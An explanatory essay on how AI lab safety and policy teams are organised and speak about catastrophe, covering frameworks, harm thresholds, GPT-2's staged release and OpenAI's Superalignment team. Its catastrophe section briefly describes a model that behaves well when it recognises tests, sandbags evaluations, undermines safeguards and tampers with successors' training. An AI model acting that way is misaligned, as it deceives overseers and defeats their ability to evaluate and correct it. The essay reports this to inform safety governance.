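# Safety and policy teams inside AI labs, and how they speak in public about catastrophe

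## Who the safety and policy teams are, and how they describe catastrophe

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, which makes Gemini. All three have safety teams, which study and try to reduce the dangers of the company's own models, and policy teams, which study the effects of AI on society and deal with governments and the public.

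Some of these employees say openly that the technology their company sells could kill millions of people, or everyone. They work with models that nobody outside the company has seen, so they know more than most of their critics. They are also paid by companies that profit when people think AI is powerful, and they can lose their jobs by saying too much. Whether such a warning deserves belief therefore depends partly on what the person and the company behind it stand to gain or lose.

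### What the staff do, and whom they answer to

Much of the research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team does this work at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call it the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, and say it now focuses more on getting its methods into production. A recruitment post by Google DeepMind staff divides the work into two parts. The first is alignment research, such as finding ways for people to supervise AI work too complex for them to check without help, or reading a model's internal computations to see how it reaches an answer. The second is developing and applying the company's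 safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

To test for dangerous abilities, staff generally pick an ability that would matter, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. They write or borrow tests that track it, push the model to do as well as it can, and compare the result with a threshold set in advance. METR, an independent evaluator, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which gives Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. A red team is a group of staff who look for dangerous behaviour by trying to provoke it.

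The results go into safety reports, which OpenAI wants to become more demanding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out the company's aim of writing a "safety case" before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this aim an aspiration and conceded that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

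Policy staff write proposals and take them to governments. Anthropic lists the priorities of its Public Policy team as model safety and transparency, protection for electricity customers, infrastructure, export controls and democratic leadership in AI, so the team's work covers more ordinary business interests as well as catastrophe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls on governments to require AI developers and those who run their models to secure the systems they control. Anthropic also has a policy research group, the Anthropic Institute, which is led by co-founder Jack Clark and combines the company's Frontier Red Team with its researchers on social and economic effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the institute's staff at around 30.

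Head counts depend heavily on who counts as safety staff. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said in court during Elon Musk's suit against the company that about 200 people work on safety there, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He included the people who build guardrails, those who write the rules for how models should behave, and investigators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, counted only people who worked on the safety of AGI. He told Fortune (2024) that there had been about 30 of them and that some 16 remained that August. The Google DeepMind team had between 30 and 50 members in 2024, depending on who is counted.

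OpenAI has often changed who its safety teams report to. Since July 2026 they have reported to Mia Glaese, whose new title is VP of Research and Safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this gives safety staff an earlier and more direct part in launch decisions. Critics answer that a team inside research has less leverage to delay a product than one outside it. The argument resumed weeks later over the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic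 model risks* (2026) presents arguments for both arrangements. Analysts who work alongside engineers may get more done than a central office whose warnings go unread, but outsiders can no longer identify one team responsible for the decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer enforces the company's framework and approves decisions on developing and releasing models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff who think the company is breaking its own rules can report it anonymously, and can choose to report to someone outside that officer's chain of command.

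### The catastrophes they describe

The labs' frameworks and their employees' public warnings return to the same few scenarios.

**Biological attack.** Few people have the skills to make and spread a biological weapon. With a model's guidance, someone with a basic science degree and a wish to kill could produce a known pathogen and release it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level when it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, an outcome that OpenAI thinks could cause millions of deaths. Anthropic draws a similar line, and its test for new weapons is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can do the work.

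**Cyber attack.** A model finds flaws in widely used software that the software's makers do not know about and, without a person guiding each step, writes working attacks that exploit them. A single group or person can then break into military or industrial systems on a scale that used to require a state. OpenAI has already placed a model at this level. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the company's first "Critical" rating for cyber attack. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyber attack.

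In a **loss of control** scenario, a lab trains a model that ends up with goals its developers did not intend. The model behaves well in tests, perhaps because it can recognise them. The company relies on it more and more, including for research and for checking the safety of other models. The model then tampers with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about them, and nobody notices until it is too late to undo the damage. Anthropic sees the near-term danger mainly inside AI companies, because models there have the most access to their successors.

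Safety staff disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Rohin Shah, who heads the Google DeepMind team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Wiblin noted that most people working on AI safety think AI systems probably would end up with such goals without a massive effort to prevent it.

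In **recursive self-improvement**, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. Progress speeds up, the better models speed it up further, and dangerous abilities arrive faster than people can test for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to define how fast is too fast. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a jump of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks), sustained for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also qualify. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, where AI plausibly caused much of the increase. The company gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if its models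 could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost.

**Seizure of power.** Taking over a country or a company normally requires many people's cooperation, but an AI workforce removes that need. In this scenario, someone with privileged access uses an internal model with fewer restrictions than the public one, or secretly retrains it to obey them, and then uses it for hacking, weapons design or persuasion before rivals can respond. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". It presents these as a goal for all developers together and says it cannot commit to meeting them alone. Its own, more modest plan is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

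OpenAI's framework has no category for a seizure of power. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, severe, measurable, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, much of what makes loss of control frightening, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining its safeguards, did not meet those criteria, and OpenAI put it on a second list for further research. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR reviewed did have thresholds for both misalignment and harmful manipulation. Employees can therefore emphasize a scenario that their company has not promised to measure.

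### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The word "catastrophic" covers very different amounts of harm. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" and defines it with numbers. Anthropic declines to give numbers and says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense. Google DeepMind also uses "severe harm", but the definitions METR quotes from its framework give no figure. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, sets the lowest threshold of the four. It counts only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

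| Document | Term | Deaths and injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | severe harm | death or grave injury of thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | catastrophic risk | no figure; "existential threats" given as an example | no figure; "fundamental destabilization of global systems" given as an example |
| Google DeepMind, framework version 3.0, as quoted by METR | severe harm | no figure | no figure |
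| California, SB 53 | catastrophic risk | death or serious injury of more than 50 people | more than $1 billion in property damage |

If a terrorist used expert-level help from a model to build a chemical weapon and killed 60 people with it, California law would count that as a catastrophe. It would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and nobody would call it an existential threat. The closest Anthropic comes to a number is a footnote on new biological and chemical weapons, which sets the benchmark at harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

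Because company and legal definitions differ, the labs keep two sets of documents. Anthropic deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance papers. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties alongside its Preparedness Framework. The governance framework uses the term "systemic risk", which comes from European law. Employees who warn of "catastrophe" in interviews seldom say which definition they mean.

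OpenAI's thresholds are also changing. In September 2026 it still used the 2025 framework to rate Astra, but it was already writing new rules.

### Forms of statement, and who signs them off

A warning can reach the public in at least seven forms, which differ in how many people inside the company must first agree to it.

The risk report, in which a lab assesses how much danger its models pose and gives its reasons, is the most heavily controlled kind of public statement. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its experts write a draft and collect criticism inside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the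 report too. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text, which makes it harder to publish something staff know is misleading. For its most capable models, Anthropic also promises an outside review if it redacts so much that readers could not judge the conclusions.

A system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who weigh a warning in a system card therefore also want to ship the product.

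Research papers also go through internal review, and companies disclose little about how it works. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months when it considered them strategically important. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes long essays on his own website and answers only to the company's board.

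Individuals make the remaining kinds of statement. A joint statement commits the people who sign it, though most readers will take a chief executive's signature as the company's own. In a personal-capacity statement, an employee says that the views are his own and not the employer's. The employer doesn't need to endorse the statement, but the employee is still bound by confidentiality, and his manager may read it. Nobody at the company approves a resignation letter, and only the agreements a person has signed limit what it can include. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

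Under SB 53, frontier developers can now be fined for playing down a danger in official publications such as system cards. The law forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Cheap words and costly signals

People have two suspicions about what the labs publish on catastrophe. One, the marketing explanation, is that labs warn of disaster because this makes their products look powerful. A company that announces a model is too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how good the model is.

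Some critics accuse large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture by asking governments for safety rules so that they can shape them. These critics also say that testing and reporting requirements will most burden smaller rivals and developers who give their models away.

Both suspicions arise because a company that cares nothing for safety can publish the same sentences as one that does. Scholars of international relations know this problem from threats and promises between states. Their answer is the costly signal, a statement or act that is believable because someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by making it. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner 2023), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender bears the cost and whether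 the sender can recover it.

*Tying hands* means making a public commitment that will be embarrassing to break. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and says that pausing alone while others continue could leave the world less safe. Whether or not that argument is right, the change shows the weakness of tying hands through a voluntary policy. The company can rewrite its own commitment, and the 2023 promise was worth only as much as a signal as the criticism that followed the change.

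A sender incurs *sunk costs* at the start and cannot recover them later. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the months until its release in March 2023 testing and adjusting it, which was time it could not get back.

*Installment costs* are costs that the sender of a signal incurs for as long as it keeps its word. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that in August 2026 OpenAI's new monitoring of its models added about 20% in computing overhead. A company that was only pretending to care about safety would be tempted to switch off such monitoring once attention faded, so the signal grows stronger the longer the monitoring stays on.

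*Reducible costs* are expenses that the sender may later earn back. Google DeepMind's research into the inner workings of its models is an example. It takes scarce researchers away from other projects, but if it succeeds, the same tools will help engineers fix commercial products. Such research is weaker evidence of concern for safety, because a company with no such concern might also do it.

The summary of CSET's *Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that openness may conflict with privacy and security. The theory is also hard to apply to the labs, because what a company gives up to send a signal is easier to see from the inside, and outsiders mostly learn of it from the company, which wants credit for it.

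The paper also became part of a fight over the control of OpenAI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board when it was published in October 2023. The paper contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, and forgo the revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work and praise Anthropic's. The New York Times reported the quarrel that November and quoted an email in which he told colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". He thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions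 of countries and companies that develop AI.

Altman reportedly objected to the damage and to who had caused it, but not to the classification of signals. Within weeks the board dismissed him, for reasons that went well beyond the paper. He returned five days later, and Toner lost her board seat.

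## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

The accusation that a lab's caution is really publicity first reached a wide audience in February 2019. OpenAI was then a non-profit research lab, little known outside its field. It had trained GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. On 14 February it published a description of the model but withheld the full version for fear of misuse.

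### A warning about fake text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, using text from 8 million web pages. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, though not reliably. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its attempts on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

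The announcement listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI was worried that GPT-2 would make deception easier, not that it would help anyone kill people, so the harms it listed were real but well short of catastrophe.

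OpenAI gave researchers a much smaller version of GPT-2 and held back the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (its trained parameters). It admitted that others could reproduce the work and that it was not sure the decision was right. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press and does not appear in the announcement. The Next Web still used it nine months later in the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

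Policy staff helped shape both the decision and its presentation. Seven people wrote the announcement, including Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director; Miles Brundage, a policy researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic with Clark and others. Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell explained their thinking the same day in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage said that labs had withheld results before, but that openly giving misuse as the reason was new, and was done in the hope that other labs would adopt the practice as a norm.

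Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower manufacturer whose product sometimes drips oil, and said most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with "we've made a slightly leaky mower". He said OpenAI had done so because it knew journalists thought such flaws got too little coverage, and it hoped a better discussion would follow. So OpenAI did want headlines about the danger, but why it wanted them is disputed.

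### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to speak of a "staged release", in which it would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and study the effects between steps. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance, although in later accounts OpenAI treats the staged release as the plan from the start.

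| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | technical paper |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | report on social impacts; template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | a stronger detector; updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

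In May OpenAI argued that the 355-million-parameter model was much less open to misuse than the full one, and that many others could already train an equally capable model. It also began sharing the larger versions with outside partners. Four research institutions eventually took part: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

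By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet released a full-size model. It concluded that coordination between labs was difficult but possible. These conversations required talking candidly about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach. By then Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

Other developers released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then the delay was mostly practice, since anyone who wanted a model of this kind could get one elsewhere.

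### Testing the text on people and software

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest record of what OpenAI learned. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, worked at OpenAI, as did her co-authors Clark and Askell.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran the credibility tests. In an early round, a person chose the best of the model's news stories, and 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The researchers then ran a test without human selection. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and each model wrote 300 continuations. A program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers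 combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. Readers often explained away errors if the story seemed plausible, though one objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but none of them suggested that a machine had written it.

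OpenAI took the small gap in scores between its two largest models as a reason to release the largest. This argument works only because the 774-million-parameter model was already public. A developer who always compares the next model with the last one can justify every release, even if the small increases add up to a large one. All the stories also came from a single opening sentence, so the scores are weak evidence about other subjects.

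Software was better than readers at spotting GPT-2's text. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's unrestricted output and 74% on the largest's, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% on text from the full model. That is still too low for a social media platform. If 100 posts in 10,000 are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will catch 95 of the fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine posts. OpenAI thought a working system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

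Researchers at Middlebury tested a more deliberate abuse by further training copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, and anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. The copies produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology of its source, and an existing detector became much worse at recognising it, though the sample was small.

OpenAI found little sign of anyone doing this in earnest. Its staff watched forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and saw people with little technical skill discuss misusing GPT-2. They found no working code and no large-scale misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement, so OpenAI's warning had probably prompted some of the interest it was monitoring.

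This evidence is not enough to determine whether the caution was necessary. The most capable version was not public for most of the period, and OpenAI acknowledged it could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

### The critics and the copies

Academic reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, reported that many language researchers thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media coverage. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, told Clark that OpenAI was hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility when other groups were working in the same area. Mark Riedl, who works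 on AI and language, called the situation "a win-win-win for OpenAI". He thought the work was good, but that withholding the model inflated its importance, prevented replication and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) recounts that OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration version of GPT-2, while researchers who doubted the company's claims could not examine the full model. Partners who got access had to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic report, proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

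The case for secrecy weakened when outsiders replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that the model could be replicated. If two students could copy it within months, withholding it would not have stopped a determined government from doing the same.

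OpenAI had conceded in February that this would happen. It argued that the field needed norms for publishing dangerous research, like those in biotechnology and computer security, before it had truly dangerous research to publish. Nearly a year before the launch, OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision from outside, arguing that researchers have to consider how people might misuse what they release.

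A few others did follow. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their news-writing model, GROVER, in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face held back some of its own models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes both the argument over GPT-2 and continued support for staged release. It also shows how easily the method fails, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered supervised access.

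### What the delay cost OpenAI

As a costly signal, the delay cost OpenAI little money, because the company was not selling GPT-2. In his newsletter *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) cites a public guess that the model cost about $50,000 to train. Anthropic's later delay of Claude, by contrast, cost it revenue.

OpenAI staff spent time over nine months on research, monitoring and contract negotiations. The lab also lost standing among the academics whose respect and labour it needs, and that was probably its largest loss. But the announcement made OpenAI famous, and the posts that opened and closed the release both ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Given those benefits, a lab that wanted only attention might have accepted the same losses.

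OpenAI's later publications are better evidence of its sincerity than the delay itself. They reported that GPT-2's text often lost coherence and that nobody seemed to be misusing the model. A company interested only in making its model look powerful had little reason to disclose either. The delay alone does not show whether OpenAI acted out of concern or for marketing, and it is reasonable to think both were present.

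Withholding weights became an even weaker sign of concern about misuse once OpenAI had products to protect, because secrecy now kept the technology from competitors as well as criminals. Tech Brew (2025) reported that, as of April 2025, OpenAI had not released the weights of another language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

### Second thoughts

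Clark has examined the release more critically than anyone else who worked on it. Writing in 2024, by then at Anthropic, he said that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly years later and with far better systems, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he expected. He said the most disruptive use was mass-producing low-grade web content for money, which OpenAI had not predicted. He also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its claims. For example, it had studied synthetic news but had done nothing comparable on impersonation. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* similarly contrasts the GPT-2 release with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, which came with evidence of thousands of software flaws.

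Clark also suspected that the slow release had backfired, because researchers built copies to prove OpenAI wrong. He estimated that by 2024 anyone could train such a model for a few hundred dollars, and wrote that "you cannot control a technology" that becomes over a hundred times cheaper in five years. The experience left him wary of proposals such as licences for AI developers when they rest on confident forecasts of danger.

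In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It now expected progress to be gradual, and believed in learning from models by releasing them.

Brundage, who had left the company in 2024, objected publicly. He said that the caution over GPT-2 had never depended on expecting a leap, and that releasing the model in steps while sharing the lessons was the same approach OpenAI now recommended. The record mostly supports him. In an interview on the day GPT-2 was announced, he had said the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". The record gives less support to his suggestion that the release was incremental throughout, since OpenAI committed to no further steps in February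 2019. His larger worry, as Nolan reported it, was that if OpenAI now remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, its staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could delay anything again.

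## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

By 2023 OpenAI was selling ChatGPT, and its warnings had shifted from fake news to human extinction. On 5 July it announced Superalignment, a research team assigned to work out how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than any human. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), such a system could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and might arrive within the decade. The company said it did not know how to steer one or stop it from "going rogue".

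Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and they wrote the announcement together. They aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the same four years. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount" and that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

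OpenAI gave up little by delaying GPT-2's release when it warned about that model. With its Superalignment warning, it promised computing power, the resource AI companies are shortest of, and a chip running safety experiments cannot also train or serve a product. If OpenAI had kept providing that computing power for four years, the pledge would have been a strong example of an installment cost. But the pledge started to benefit OpenAI before the company had given up anything, because the announcement also advertised jobs to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment.

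### A plan to automate the research

In 2023 developers aligned chatbots mainly by having people rate a model's answers and training the model to give the kind they preferred. The method works only when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI expected it to fail for systems much smarter than their supervisors.

Its proposed solution was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to run it on the harder problem. Before anyone could rely on such a system, the team had to do three things:

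1. Find a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, and the team would study how models apply what they learned on checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal computations.
3. Test the checks themselves, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's methods caught them.

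OpenAI also defined success for the team as producing evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

The team published one notable result, in December 2023, from experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as humans would have to supervise a future superintelligence. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), cites a source who said that more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power.

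### The team's last months

Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. He later wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in it. After Altman returned, Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, and Kahn's sources said he had no further role in directing the team. They also said nobody else on the team had enough standing inside the company to win arguments over computing power.

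OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike explained why in a series of posts on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI.

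Sutskever's farewell was very different. As Fortune (2024) reported, he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial".

The company told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They described an approach that relied on rigorous testing and close feedback between safety work and model development, but did not answer Leike's complaint about computing power. Kahn read this as a shift from theorizing about future systems to testing the models OpenAI was then building.

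That view of how to do safety research is defensible, and OpenAI described its own approach similarly in 2025 when it looked back on GPT-2. But the view is hard to reconcile with the July 2023 announcement, which called for research on systems that did not yet exist because the methods for current ones would stop working.

### What 20% meant, and what the team got

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's share was always far below 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but leadership routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage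 got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. One said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

All six spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares under the company's exit agreements. They may also have shared Leike's grievance. Still, their accounts agree on the central point, which a second investigation supported in 2026. According to a summary by Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team got about 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

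The 20% OpenAI pledged and the 1 to 2% Tech Brew reported may not have the same base. If they do, OpenAI delivered between a twentieth and a tenth of what it had promised. The pledge was a share of a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Tech Brew gives no base for its figure. If it is a share of everything OpenAI was running in the months that followed, and the company was adding chips, then the same percentage represents more computing power.

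The pledge was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose the hardware secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The table shows what OpenAI would have owed in the first year on each reading, and how much of that amount 1 to 2% would have covered. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's total computing power was twice its July 2023 level.

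| Reading of the pledge | Owed in year one | Delivered, if 1–2% is of July 2023 computing power | Delivered, if 1–2% is of a doubled total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20 units | 5–10% of the debt | 10–20% |
| 5% in each of four years | 5 units | 20–40% | 40–80% |
| 1–2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1–2 units | about all | more than all |

On the first reading, which is how most people would have understood the promise, OpenAI fell far short whichever total the team's share is measured against. For 1 to 2% of OpenAI's total computing power to equal the pledge, that total would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold within months. Kahn's sources measured against the same total as the pledge, and all said the team got nowhere near 20% of it, though they gave no figure.

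On the last reading, OpenAI had broken no promise by May 2024. It would have owed the team 14 to 17 units in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team in the first. Outsiders can check almost nothing about a pledge that a company can keep for three years by handing over 1%, so such a pledge barely constrains the company.

OpenAI also did not make clear which teams would benefit. It promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that alignment work outside the Superalignment team counted towards the 20%. Altman and Brockman did not make that argument in their reply to Leike. The South China Morning Post had reported the promise more simply, saying that OpenAI was devoting 20% of its computing power to the problem.

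### Who left, and what came next

The departures continued through the summer. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, the number of AGI safety staff had fallen by nearly half by August 2024, from about 30 to about 16. Those who left included John Schulman, another co-founder, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "individually giving up". He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AGI risk was considered fit to publish.

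OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that it welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. It gave no count of its own. Kokotajlo's figures are a well-informed estimate from a critic of the company. He acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, and that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar work on other teams.

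OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority there. The argument for the move, which OpenAI made again in 2026, was that safety staff gain influence by working inside research. But they also compete with other researchers for chips, and Superalignment had been losing that competition even as a separate team backed by a public promise.

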